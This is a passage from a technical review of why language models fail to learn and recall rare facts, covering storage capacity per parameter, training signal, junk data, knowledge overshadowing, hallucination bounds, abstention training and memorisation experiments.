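These cases limit the third step of the gradient argument, which infers that an example with a small share of the push on the weights leaves a weak trace that other updates may undo. The second step still holds, since a rare example contributes little to training as a whole. But that contribution can last if later updates mostly push the weights in unrelated directions. An isolated fact may be only partly protected in this way. A village's name is a distinctive cue for its founding date, but the words "was founded in" also appear in sentences about thousands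 of other villages, nearly all with a different year.

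## Whether the limit is training signal or storage room

A weak training signal and limited storage can each produce a frequency threshold, so finding a threshold doesn't identify its cause. The two explanations predict different ways to change it. If the training signal is the limit, a model of fixed size should learn rarer facts when it sees them more often, when those exposures are closer together, or when the batch size suits them better. If storage is the limit, these changes shouldn't matter once training has gone on long enough. Instead, the threshold should fall as the model gains parameters and rise as the training text contains more worth storing.

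| Change, with everything else fixed | If training signal is the limit | If room is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| More exposures to each fact | The model learns rarer facts | No change after enough training |
| Longer gaps between exposures | The model loses more rare facts | No change |
| More parameters | Little change, unless larger models learn more per exposure | The model learns rarer facts |
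| More text with patterns worth storing | Harm only through interference | Rare facts lose their room |
| More text with nothing worth storing | Harm if it interferes | No change |

Adding text to a corpus is an ambiguous test because it both spaces out the exposures and gives the model more to store. In a cleaner test, Huang and colleagues widened the gaps between exposures while keeping the task's share of the text the same. The larger gaps did harm, which favours training signal over storage room as the limit.

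### How much a parameter can hold

It is easier to tell whether a model has run out of storage if we know how much it can hold. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this capacity by training versions of GPT-2 with 1 million to 500 million parameters only on biographies of invented people. Each person had a randomly chosen gender, birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, which together take 47.6 bits to record.

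A model's loss on the names and attributes, excluding the words around them, shows how many bits it has stored. If the losses on one person's attributes add up to 5 bits, the model has stored 42.6 of the 47.6 bits those attributes contain. Names add to the total because the model has to learn which of 160 million possible names occur in the data. The names and attributes of a million people come to about 55 million bits.

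After 1,000 exposures to each person, the models that stored the most per parameter held just over 2 bits, and none held more than 2.3. Models learned the data almost perfectly when it required 1.8 bits per parameter or less, so about 30 million parameters would be enough for the million people. Depth and width made little difference. Rounding each weight from 16 bits to 8 after training had almost no effect, but rounding to 4 bits cut storage to 0.7 bits per parameter.

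These bits measure what a model has encoded, which may be more than it can recall, as WikiProfile found in released models. When every biography of a person used the same words, the models stored nearly as much as they did with varied wording, but earlier work had shown that models trained this way could use almost none of it to answer questions. Models trained on varied wording could answer questions about most of what they had stored, after some fine-tuning on questions about other people.

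Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They used sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each sequence 704. If a sequence can be encoded in only 300 bits using the trained model, the model has stored the other 404. As the researchers added sequences, the total stored rose until it levelled off at an amount roughly proportional to the number of parameters. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

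The two figures probably differ because the measurements count different things. Random tokens have no grammar, so a model can devote nearly all its weights to the sequences. A model trained on biographies must also learn 50 ways of stating each attribute, but this knowledge doesn't count towards the 2 bits. The random sequences were also repeated far more often. A million training steps with 2,048 sequences each would show the model every sequence in a set of 16,000 about 128,000 times. Morris and colleagues describe the 2-bit figure as an estimate from quantisation (storing weights at lower precision), but Allen-Zhu and Li calculated it from the losses of 16-bit models and tested quantisation separately.

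At 2 bits per parameter, a seven-billion-parameter model could store 14 billion bits of knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li believe this exceeds the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. They estimate that the two contain at most 20.5 billion words, so the claim holds only if the text averages less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word, which they did not measure. If they are roughly right, Wikipedia's size alone can't explain why models this large fail on facts it states, though the same weights also store what the model learns from the rest of the web.

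### Fewer exposures, less storage

With 100 exposures to each person, Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored only about 1 bit per parameter, roughly half of what they stored with 1,000. The models were no smaller, so they still had room for more. This favours the view that training signal was the limit, although the shorter runs also had fewer updates, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of exposures from that of training time.

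Ease of training also mattered at 100 exposures. At that point, GPT-2 stored 1.3 times as much as models built like Llama and Mistral, but after 1,000 exposures they stored about the same amount. The researchers traced the gap to a type of feed-forward layer that is harder to train. *Physics of Language Models* (2025), a later part of the same series, compares model designs at 100 exposures because longer training brings them to similar levels. If the models had run out of room by 100 exposures, a design that trains more easily would have had little advantage.

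Morris and colleagues found a similar shortfall with their largest datasets. One of their models stored about the same total across a wide range of dataset sizes, but 18 per cent less with 4 million sequences and 45 per cent less with 8 million. Over a million training steps, the model would have seen each sequence about 510 times in the smaller of these two datasets and 260 times in the larger. The researchers expect that further training would have brought both totals closer to the maximum. Giving a model more data can therefore reduce the total it learns in a fixed training time, which a storage limit alone would not cause.

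*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measures storage in adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train on top of a finished model. For several models, the measured storage was zero for the largest set of random sequences after 16,000 training steps. The adapter for one of them, Qwen2.5-0.5B, had learned something, since the code length of random sequences it had never seen fell from 1,068 bits to about 840. But no training sequence's code length fell below 704 bits, the length of a random sequence for a model with no memory of it. Smaller datasets gave positive measurements, so the zero reflects too little training on each sequence and does not measure the adapter's capacity.

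### What junk data does

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested what happens when useful facts make up a small part of the text. One eighth of the training text was biographies the models were meant to learn, and the rest described 100 million other people and served as junk. Each person in the useful set still had 100 exposures, so training took eight times as long. The table gives approximate storage of the useful facts in bits per parameter, calculated from the reductions they reported. A dash marks a combination with no reported figure.

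| Exposures per useful person | No junk | Varied junk | Varied junk, useful text marked | Repetitive junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 300 | – | 0.33 | 1 | – |
| 600 | – | 0.67 | – | – |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.77 | – | – |

At 100 exposures, the varied junk cut storage of useful facts by a factor of 20, but it did not do this by filling the space those facts needed. With 200,000 people in the useful data, each person in the junk data appeared about 1.4 times (the paper gives 0.2, which leaves out the factor of seven), and the models learned almost nothing about the people in the junk data. If storage had been allocated by frequency, the models would have kept the facts about the people in the useful data, who appeared about 70 times as often, and stored none of the junk.

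The useful facts' smaller share of the text doesn't explain the loss either. In the version with repetitive junk, seven eighths of the text described the same 1,000 people repeatedly. The useful facts had the same share of the text and recurred at the same intervals as before, yet the models stored as much as they did without junk. The difference is probably in the gradients. A model soon learns to predict the facts about the 1,000 people, and the factor 1 − p then shrinks their gradients almost to nothing. It never learns the facts about the 100 million, so their birth dates and employers keep producing large gradients that disturb weights the useful facts also need.

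The marker was a special token at the start of every useful biography. It didn't increase the model's storage capacity or the number of exposures, but it reduced the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Allen-Zhu and Li compare it to a web address at the top of a page, from which a model could learn which sites are rich in knowledge. The marker may reduce interference by letting the model process the two kinds of text in partly separate ways.

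*Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) describes a related effect as competition for capacity. A 35-million-parameter model learned 15,000 invented profiles in two formats, biographies and question-and-answer pairs. It answered the questions almost perfectly but did worse on the biographies, where its accuracy improved when each format had its own set of tokens. However, if a profile contains about 50 bits, all 15,000 contain less than a million bits, about a hundredth of what the model could hold at 2 bits per parameter. Interference or incomplete training therefore seems a more likely cause than a lack of room.

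Varied junk contains very little that is useful for a model to learn, while ordinary web text is full of useful patterns, so web text can take up storage room as well as interfere. This may explain why longer training made up for most of the damage in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment but not in Gu and colleagues' run with 80 per cent web text, where even 3,000 exposures to each biography were not enough. That failure is among the best evidence that storage room is the limit, since the model had far more repetition than Allen-Zhu and Li needed.

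### Changing one cause at a time

In *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) varied capacity, training time and sampling noise separately. They mainly studied ambiguous contexts, such as "the cat sat on the", which many words could follow. They found that models predict the next word less accurately in these contexts than in contexts with a single likely continuation, even when both occur equally often.

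They measure ambiguity by k, the number of equally likely next tokens. For a model's last layer, with h dimensions and a vocabulary of d tokens, their theory gives four results:

- The number of contexts the layer can store is roughly proportional to hd/k.
- With ideal inputs, the layer can represent any set of k continuations if it has at least 2k dimensions.
- Late in training, the loss in excess of the minimum is about k/t, where t is training time.
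- Learning from sampled tokens leaves a permanent error proportional to (k − 1)/k.

A village's founding date has one right answer, so k is 1. The permanent error is then zero, and the requirement of two dimensions is easily met. The remaining limits on learning such a fact are capacity and training time.

To test the theory, the researchers trained transformers on artificial text in which each word's probability depends only on the two words before it. They took these probabilities from word counts in a collection of simple stories, so they knew the correct next-word probabilities for each of about 1.1 million word pairs. They then estimated a frequency threshold, which is how often a pair had to occur for the model's excess loss to fall to 0.5. When only one word can follow a pair, an excess loss of 0.5 means the model gives that word a probability of 61 per cent.

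The threshold fell when the researchers enlarged the model and when they trained it longer, as expected if storage room and training signal both matter. Extra parameters stopped helping in the largest models, which the researchers attribute to the fixed length of training. As the theory predicts, adding embedding dimensions or removing the sampling noise helped with ambiguous contexts but made hardly any difference to contexts with only one continuation.

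A simpler experiment shows the limit shifting from training signal to storage as the number of contexts grows. Zucchet and colleagues trained a single layer of 65,536 weights on different numbers of contexts, with k ranging from 1 to 32. With up to 768 contexts, the excess loss kept falling roughly in inverse proportion to training time at every level of ambiguity. Adding contexts slowed learning even after accounting for each one being seen less often, presumably because of interference. At 1,536 contexts and above, the loss curves flattened. The layer still learned the less ambiguous contexts, which need less storage, but the loss on the others stayed high.

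In this experiment, a loss that is still falling indicates too little training, and one that has levelled off indicates too little storage room. The test is less reliable for a rare fact in a language model, because training on other text can overwrite the fact between exposures, which can also stop the loss from falling.

The effect of ambiguity also appears in ordinary text. Zucchet and colleagues compared OLMo-2 1B with the 13-billion-parameter version, whose predictions they used as a stand-in for the true probabilities. Among contexts with the same estimated frequency, the smaller model was less accurate on the ambiguous ones. Some rare contexts were exceptions, because both models could copy the answer from earlier in the passage.

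### The exchange rate between size and frequency

Studies of released models can't control training, but they cover much larger models. Smith and colleagues fitted their S-shaped curve for the quality of scholarly references with these coefficients:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

The paper does not give the unit for P, but it must be billions of parameters, because otherwise the formula would predict nearly perfect references from every model. S is the number of scholarly works on the topic. Ten times as many works add 0.46 to the sum in brackets. Multiplying the parameters by 10^(0.46/1.48), or 2.05, adds the same amount, so ten times as much literature on a topic has about the same predicted effect as doubling the parameters.

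This exchange rate probably understates the value of repetition. A new paper on malaria gives a model one more reference to learn but may do little to repeat the old ones, so ten times the literature provides much less than ten times the exposures to any one reference. Gu and colleagues, who controlled how often each fact appeared, found that the frequency threshold was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.152. At that rate, making a fact ten times as frequent has about the same effect as using a model with 7.4 times the parameters.

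In Smith and colleagues' data, model size explains 42 per cent of the variation in quality, and topic frequency another 18 per cent. These shares depend on which models and topics the researchers chose, and a crude measure of exposure will explain less than a good one, so they don't show that storage room matters more than exposure. Models of the same size also differed widely. Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters scored 0.32, while Qwen3 with eight billion scored 0.05 without reasoning. Both had about the same storage room, so the difference must come from their training or design.

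The very largest models still do much worse on obscure topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, the subject of about 1.2 million works. It scored 0.43 on the prevention of school dropout in rural areas, the subject of 32. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the second topic, but their printed coefficients give a lower figure. A quality of 0.90 requires the sum in brackets to be 2.20, so

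log₁₀ P = (2.20 + 5.19 − 0.46 × 1.51) / 1.48 = 4.52

and P is about 33,000 billion, or 33 trillion. Changing the coefficient of 1.48 by its standard error of 0.09, with the others fixed, moves the answer to 18 or 66 trillion. Either estimate is also a long way beyond the largest model in the fit, which has 405 billion parameters.

The threshold also shows up in how often the references themselves are cited. The references that models recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Larger models therefore recall less-cited references within the same set of topics.

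This study is observational, so it can't show whether extra room caused that improvement. Larger models often have better training data too, and the researchers could not inspect the data or change how often a reference appeared in it. The grading is also a concern because one of the researchers co-founded SourceVerify, the service that checked the references. His four co-authors compared the service's results with human ratings and excluded his ratings. The service agreed with 94.4 per cent of the human ratings and never accepted an invented reference. All its errors were failures to confirm real papers. If these errors are more common for obscure papers, they exaggerate the effect of topic frequency.

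### No gain over time at the same size

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, first released in April 2026 and since revised, tested whether newer models store more facts in the same number of parameters. It compared open models on questions in seven tiers of obscurity, covering subjects such as founding years, places and computer scientists. Across 93 models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added 15.9 percentage points to accuracy, and size explained 91 per cent of the variation.

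The fit is this close partly because of how the questions were chosen. The author used six models of different sizes to sort questions into tiers, and dropped any question that a smaller model answered correctly and a larger one missed. This favours questions on which accuracy rises with model size.

The trend over time is more informative, because training methods changed greatly between September 2023 and June 2026. If they were the main limit on rare facts, one would expect models of a given size to have improved. On many other benchmarks, the number of parameters needed to reach a given score has halved about every three and a half months. The same progress on these questions would have raised accuracy at a fixed size by 1.29 points a month, but the measured gain over that period was 0.13 points a month, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33.

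This is the strongest evidence among released models that storage room is the limit, but it does not rule out training signal. Developers may have improved the training signal for mathematics and code without giving rare facts any more exposures. Accuracy on rare facts would then have stayed flat even if training signal were the limit.

In mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number in use (R² of 0.67 against 0.41). In Allen-Zhu and Li's controlled experiment, a model with 32 experts per layer used 8.8 per cent of its parameters at a time, but after 1,000 exposures it stored less per parameter by a factor of only 1.3. Both results suggest that facts take up room throughout the weights, as the capacity account assumes.

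Other results in the same study depend more on exposure to the particular fact. Among the most prominent entities, models gave the right name 73 per cent of the time but the right founding year only 47 per cent. For the most obscure entities, the figures were 30 and 26 per cent. Many texts name a famous bridge, but few say when it opened. The founding years of towns and other places were 31 points harder than the places' prominence would suggest, while those of journals were 20 points easier. The author's explanation is that a town's founding date usually appears in one part of its Wikipedia page, and most other writing about the town omits it. These comparisons show that a fact's own frequency matters, but they don't show why, because a capacity limit would also lead a model to drop the rarely stated date.

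Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the original analysis and judged 9.4 per cent of the questions ambiguous or wrong. They still found no improvement over time in any of their checks, even after removing the models used to sort the questions, but the size estimates for closed models did not hold up. After corrections, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, and they don't regard the new figure as reliable either. The author replied that he had known the paper was premature. The revised version removes 89 questions, stops penalising wrong answers and gives wide ranges for closed models. It also withdraws the earlier finding that every model scored near zero on the hardest tier, because that result came from the scoring method.

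### Where the two limits meet

If recall depends on a fact's signal exceeding the noise from other facts, as Smith and colleagues propose, room and training signal are two parts of one limit. The noise comes from superposition, the storage of facts in overlapping directions. Two random directions in a space of N dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√N, which is 0.032 for 1,000 dimensions and 0.016 for 4,000. If s is the strength with which training has stored a fact, the model recalls the fact when

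s > 1/√N

leaving out constants and the number of competing facts. Quadrupling the dimensions lets the model recall a fact stored half as strongly. If strength is proportional to exposures, such a fact needs half as many.

On this view, a model may have no sharp point at which it is full. The formula is only a plausible account, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that other explanations could account for the same curve.

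The two limits should matter to different degrees for different facts. A fact can appear thousands of times in the ordinary text a small model trains on, and the model may still use its capacity for patterns that improve prediction more. At the other extreme, according to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters can't reliably give the field of a researcher with 10 to 50 citations and name one of their real papers, systems, institutions or colleagues. At 2 bits per parameter, that model could hold 3.2 trillion bits. Storing 100 bits about each of a million such researchers would take only 1/32,000 of that capacity.

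For facts this rare, a weak training signal is a likelier limit than storage room. Many of these people probably appear in far fewer documents than the hundreds of exposures that models needed to approach their capacity in the controlled experiments. The model could still lack room for these facts if more frequent material fills the rest of its capacity, but extra parameters may help mainly by letting it retain and recall more from each exposure.

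## What models produce in place of a rare fact

A model that is missing a fact usually gives an answer anyway, whether the training signal was too weak or the model lacked the capacity to store the fact. When a user asks for the birth year of an obscure footballer, the model usually gives a specific year, in the same tone it uses for facts it has learned. This tendency begins with the training loss, which penalizes the model for predicting no answer where the text gives one.

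### Why the gap gets filled

Suppose a model has learned that players with a certain career were born in one of five years, but has kept nothing about this particular player. The years occur among such players in these proportions:

| Birth year | 1968 | 1969 | 1970 | 1971 | 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of players (%) | 10 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 10 |

The model's average loss is lowest, at 2.12 bits, when its probabilities match these shares. Giving 1970 a probability of 90 per cent and splitting the rest evenly would raise the loss to 3.25 bits. Moving half the probability to "an unknown year" would raise it to 3.12, because biographies that give a birth year don't contain those words.

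To answer a question, the model has to turn the probabilities into text. If it samples from them, it gives the right year 26 per cent of the time (the sum of the squared shares). If it always picks the most likely year, it writes "1970" and is wrong for 60 per cent of such players. The probabilities accurately reflect how uncertain the year is, but in both cases the reader sees only a single year.

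In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a co-author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Sampling from many possible dates would produce this kind of variation between attempts.

### Facts seen once and the rate of fabrication

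Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, worked out how often this must happen. They used the Good-Turing estimate, a 1950s method for judging how much a sample has missed. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be new as the share of observations that occur exactly once in the sample. An observation removed at random is new to the remaining sample only if it occurred once, so this share indicates how often a further observation would be new.

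Their example is sentences about who ate what for lunch, where and when. If half of these sentences in the training text report a lunch that no other sentence mentions, about half of future sentences will report lunches the model has never seen. A calibrated model is one whose probabilities match, on average, how often statements occur in real text. Such a model must leave about half its probability for unseen lunches. It can't tell which of them really happened, and false ones vastly outnumber true ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to fabrications. With n training documents, the following bound holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent:

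fabrication rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements / false statements) − 7/√n

A perfectly calibrated model still fabricates some of its statements when many facts appear only once in its training data. If it is trained on a million documents, 20 per cent of the facts appear only once, and there are a billion false statements for each true one, at least 19.3 per cent of its statements are fabricated.

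This bound is useless for birthdays because each person has 364 false dates for one true one, which makes the third term 0.82. Kalai and colleagues' 2025 theorem fixes this problem and also covers prompts and "I don't know" responses. With 100 million training examples and a once-seen share of 20 per cent, the theorem gives a minimum of about 18 per cent for birthdays, again for a calibrated model.

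The 2023 proof assumes that the training text contains only true statements, with at most one fact per document, and that no pattern makes one unseen statement more likely than another. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a version with weaker assumptions no longer proves anything once the corpus is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements.

The theorem concerns content that never entered the training data. It uses once-seen facts only to estimate how many facts the corpus left out, so a calibrated model could reproduce every one of them and still fabricate at the same rate. The compression argument instead concerns content that was in the training data but that the model didn't retain. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to fabricate facts that appear more than once. They give the example of references to academic papers, which usually appear on several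 websites, and suggest limited capacity as one possible cause when models invent them. The theorem also doesn't explain failures on facts with dozens of relevant documents.

The bound also applies only to calibrated models. Ordinary training pushes a model towards calibration, because a model that could lower its loss just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down has not reached a minimum. But developers need not stop at ordinary training. A program that looks up a fixed list of questions and otherwise replies "I don't know" is a very poor predictor of text, but, as Kalai and colleagues note, it never fabricates.

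### How limited memory leads to confident errors

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, studied a setting with no unseen facts. Every statement outside the training set counts as false, so a model with enough memory could be right about everything. They found that a model with too little memory still fabricates.

The model receives one plausible statement at a time and gives its confidence, from 0 to 1, that the statement is a known fact. The score is the logarithmic loss, averaged separately over true and false statements. Guo and Li prove that the memory needed per fact equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's confidences on true and on false statements, a measure in bits of how different the two sets of confidences are. The best use of limited memory is to give every fact the same high confidence, give a fraction q of the false statements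 that confidence too, and give the other false statements zero. The memory used is then

bits per fact = log₂(1/q)

Xu and colleagues' limit on accepting true statements has the same form. Guo and Li add that every other pattern of confidences does worse under this loss, including one that gives doubtful statements an intermediate score.

Birthdays illustrate the formula, though they fit its setting only loosely. A model with 3 bits about each person's birthday accepts one in eight of the 364 false dates, or about 45. It has narrowed 365 dates down to about 46, including the true one, and can't tell them apart. If half the statements in a test give true dates and half give false ones, the model's best confidence for each of the 46 is 1/(1 + 1/8), or 89 per cent. A threshold strict enough to reject the false dates would also reject the true one.

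The high confidence depends on that mix of questions. If all 365 dates for each person came up equally often, the best confidence for each of the 46 would be about 2 per cent. The theorem is therefore a better description of a model judging a suggested date than of one choosing a date itself.

Its other assumptions, also strong, are that the facts follow no pattern, that they are a tiny share of all plausible statements, and that training makes the best possible use of memory. All facts count equally, so there is no advantage in storing some in full and dropping others, as happens under the capacity cut-off. "Memory" here means the information the model holds about these facts, which may be far less than its total capacity.

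To test the prediction, Guo and Li trained small transformers to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. The models gave some false strings the same high confidence as true ones, and the model with one parameter per string used about 12 per cent more information than the theoretical minimum for its error rates. But when the training loss put little weight on the true strings, the confidences spread out instead of gathering at two points. They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B on 10,000 random identity numbers or real book numbers, and it came within 14 to 22 per cent of the minimum. All these models were trained on false statements labelled as false, which ordinary web text doesn't supply, so the experiments support the theorem more than they explain how a chatbot comes to fabricate.

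### Common facts that displace related ones

Fabrications often come from a more common fact that resembles the one in the question, a pattern the theorem doesn't capture because it treats all false statements alike. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, asked OLMo-7B for outstanding female AI scientists. Its list included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men, so the output reflected "AI scientists" but not "female". They counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists in the model's training corpus and none of female ones.

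To control the frequencies, the researchers trained models on random strings of tokens. Each rare string shared most of its tokens with 10 to 100 common strings, but had its own distinguishing token and answer. They measured how often a model gave the common answer to the rare prompt, as a percentage of how often it gave that answer to the common prompt.

| Model | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
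| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 46.6 | 74.2 | 92.6 | 95.8 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 38.9 | 80.3 | 94.7 | 99.5 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 63.4 | 85.1 | 87.0 | 92.7 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.5 | 86.2 | 96.3 | 100.0 |

The training data contained the right answer to every rare prompt and no false statements. At a ratio of 100 to 1, the models gave the common answer almost every time. Stronger weight decay made the problem worse, which fits the evidence that weight decay harms rare tokens most.

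Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained further models from scratch and found that the rate rises linearly with the logarithm of the frequency ratio, of model size, and of the length of the whole prompt relative to its distinguishing part. The trend fitted on artificial strings predicted the rates in models fine-tuned on ordinary language with an average error of 8 per cent. The effect of length also appeared in GPT-4o. When the researchers asked about a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, the model put the chance of finding it alive at 0 per cent. When they lengthened the prompt to describe the rest of the apparatus, it answered 50 per cent, as in the original puzzle about a living cat.

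The claim about model size is less well supported. In the table, the largest Pythia model has the lowest rate at both 50 to 1 and 100 to 1, and Llama differs from Pythia in more than size. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the many experiments in which larger models recalled more rare facts. Those experiments mostly used questions about separate subjects, while these prompts differ only slightly from a common one, so a tendency to generalise causes more errors.

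Some of the overshadowed answers remain in the weights. Zhang and colleagues compared a model's predictions with and without the neglected words in the prompt, then favoured the answers that those words made more likely. On questions about the time of an event, this raised a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model's accuracy from 41 to 65 per cent without further training.

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, invented 50 pairs of people who shared four facts and differed in a fifth. They then trained three existing models on text that linked one shared fact at a time more often to one person than to the other. The greater the imbalance, the more strongly the models favoured the person linked to that fact more often, although it was true of both. The effect was about ten times as strong in Ministral-3 as in Llama-3.2. When the researchers removed keywords from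 questions about real scientists, the models' preferences shifted about as much on questions they had answered correctly as on those they had got wrong. A strong association causes an error only when it outweighs the other evidence in the question.

This kind of displacement may explain fewer of the errors about obscure subjects. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates fabrications that draw on a real association with the subject from those that don't. In Llama 3 8B, fabrications based on a real association arose mainly with popular subjects and hardly ever with the least popular ones. A model that has learned almost nothing about a person has no stronger fact about them to confuse with the right one. Instead, it produces details typical of such people, much as small models fill invented references with common surnames.

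### When the training text disagrees

Real training text also contains errors, and a rare fact may appear in only two documents that contradict each other. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) studied such conflicts by training models on 5,000 mathematical problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The errors were random in one version, while in the other a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem.

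Earlier studies usually compared the correct answer with one false answer, which can be misleading. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 50 per cent and each of ten errors 5 per cent, the correct answer is more probable than any single error, even though the model is only reproducing the proportions in its training text. Krestnikov instead calculated the correct answer's share of the total probability of all the answers his error generator could produce. On this measure, a model that only matches the frequencies in the text scores 50 per cent.

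When the wrong answers were random errors, a model with 86 million parameters preferred the correct answer in 59.0 per cent of pairs, and smaller models showed no preference for it. When the wrong answers followed the consistent false rule, models of all four sizes preferred the correct answer in 43.5 to 48.8 per cent of pairs, and in close to half once the answers had equal lengths. Models trained on Wikipedia paragraphs in which every "France" was replaced with "Japan" didn't prefer the originals either. Frequency mattered much more: when 60 per cent of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false answer in 72 per cent of pairs, and when 80 per cent did, it preferred the false answer in 90 per cent.

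The first version of the paper attributed the preference for truth to compression, since unrelated errors take more bits to describe than one correct rule. The revised version withdraws this explanation. When Krestnikov increased the number of constants in a false rule from 1 to 64, the rule took longer to describe, but the correct answer's share fell slightly, from 55.6 to 51.3 per cent. The model's ability to predict which error would appear did matter. In a 474-million-parameter model, the correct answer's share was 54.9 per cent when the error was chosen at random and 43.4 per cent when it depended on a digit in the problem, though lower confidence in the arithmetic might account for part of that drop.

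These are small models trained on artificial mathematics, but the results give little reason to expect training to correct a mistake about an obscure subject. If one website gets a village's founding date wrong and several others copy it, the error is consistent and appears more often than the correct date.

### Being wrong and failing to decline

A model that lacks a fact can still decline to answer. Whether it does depends largely on training after pretraining, and Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests encourage developers to train models to guess. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". For the footballer, guessing 1970 earns 0.4 points on average and declining earns none. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points on average, so declining is better. In general, if a wrong answer loses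 t/(1 − t) points, answering is worthwhile only when the model's chance of being right exceeds t. Kalai and colleagues propose stating t in the instructions for each question.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for declining to answer. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), published in *Nature*, they again argue that such grading encourages fabrication. *TIAR* (2026) applies the same criticism to reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers. This argument about incentives does not establish how much current fabrication comes from grading.

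Current results show that knowing facts and declining to guess are separate abilities. Artificial Analysis reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers, as opposed to refusals, among the questions a model fails to answer correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 is the most accurate model on AA-Omniscience, but its net score implies a hallucination rate of more than 50 per cent. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, at 4 per cent, followed by the small model LFM3-1.7B at 8 per cent. In an earlier Artificial Analysis ranking, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1 per cent. It almost never invented an answer, even though a model with about a billion parameters can hold few of the facts in this test.

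Developers can train models to say "I don't know" by rewarding that answer during reinforcement learning, as *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) does. Moderate rewards cut wrong answers significantly without badly reducing performance, especially in larger models, and the size of the reward sets the balance between errors and performance. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) confirms that such training reduces fabrication, but notes that each trained model then answers a fixed share of questions. The paper argues for comparing models only at equal answer rates, because a model can avoid nearly all errors by answering almost nothing.

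In Guo and Li's theory, when memory is limited, a stricter threshold reduces fabrication only by making the model reject more true facts. Reducing both errors requires more memory for those facts. Training a model to decline stores no additional birth dates, so a drop in its fabrication rate is not evidence that it has retained more of its training text.

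## What losing rare content costs in model quality

A language model that has lost a village's founding date will wrongly answer a question that hardly anyone asks. Whether many such losses make the model worse overall depends on how much of its other performance relies on rare content. Feldman's theorem quantifies the added error from failing to memorise rare examples, but only for an idealised learner. To measure the effect in real networks, researchers have removed memorised content from the training data or the trained weights and recorded what else got worse.

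### Training without memorised images

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on image classifiers. To estimate the counterfactual memorisation of every training image, they trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, a smaller one. They trained each network on a random 70 per cent of the images, because leaving out one image at a time would have taken millions of training runs. They used the same networks to estimate how much each training image influenced accuracy on each test image.

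About 32 per cent of the ImageNet training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Training without them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6. The memorised images therefore contributed more to accuracy than average ones, even though some were mislabelled. The researchers suggest that most of the randomly chosen images were easy ones that the network could do without.

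Results for individual images support the theory more directly. On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 points. Removing the training images in these pairs lowered accuracy on the whole test set from 76.1 to 73.5 per cent. Nearly all of this drop came from the 888 test images in the pairs, where accuracy fell from 72.1 to 45.4 per cent, so each memorised image helped with almost nothing beyond one or a few similar images.

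Some of these pairs exist only because of how the images were collected. The strongest influences, above 0.4, nearly always came from near-duplicates or photographs taken in one session. More than 80 per cent of the influences were weaker, and most of those pairs showed similar but separate scenes. The benefit also depends on how varied the data are. The researchers found only 35 such pairs among handwritten digits, which vary little.

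### Removing narrow directions from a language model

Training thousands of large language models would cost far too much, so Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, edited finished ones. The curvature of the loss along a direction in the weights measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move along it. Like the gradient, curvature averages over the data by frequency:

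average curvature = Σ p_i × curvature for example i

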